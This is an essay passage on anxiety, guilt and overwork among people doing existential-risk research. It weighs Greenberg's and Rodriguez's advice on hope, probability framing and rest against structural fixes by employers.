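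This argument may help against despair, but it could make overwork worse. If an hour of research is worth as much as the argument implies, stopping work is always hard to justify. More than half of Greenberg's respondents already felt guilty and two thirds couldn't switch off, so for many of them a reminder of how valuable their work is would be the wrong way to help.

Rodriguez focuses on the futures in which effort matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, a 10% chance that it is safe whatever anyone does, and a 20% chance that the outcome depends on what people do. A project that raises the chance of success in that last group from 40% to 50% adds two percentage points to the overall chance. Ignoring the other futures is sound when choosing between projects, because no project changes them, but it misleads someone deciding how much of their life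 to give up for the work, because it makes the project look five times as valuable as it is. It also doesn't justify assuming that a favourite plan will succeed, the habit Yudkowsky warned against.

In a written summary of the interview, Rodriguez (2026) reports that some respondents felt less anxious once they began concrete work, since doing something was easier to bear than waiting. This suggests that some people are anxious before they start and become less so as they work. But anyone whom the work made more anxious had a reason to leave, so we would expect to hear this from those who stayed.

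Greenberg doesn't think hope requires good odds. He would tell anyone certain of doom that they were overconfident, and he thinks anyone less than certain has something to work for. He recommends the attitude of a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. He also asks people to imagine a dial that controls their fear. Rodriguez, who used to feel that intense fear was the only proportionate response to the danger, would turn it down a long way, though not to zero.

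He gives similar advice about effort. An athlete who cares only about winning the Olympics still rests, because training at full strength every day leads to injury. This argument works even for someone who fully accepts the success-or-doom framing, because it appeals only to their chance of success. But if most of the strain comes from ordinary working conditions, employers could relieve more of it than a change of attitude would, by offering longer contracts, training managers and no longer admiring people for never taking a day off.
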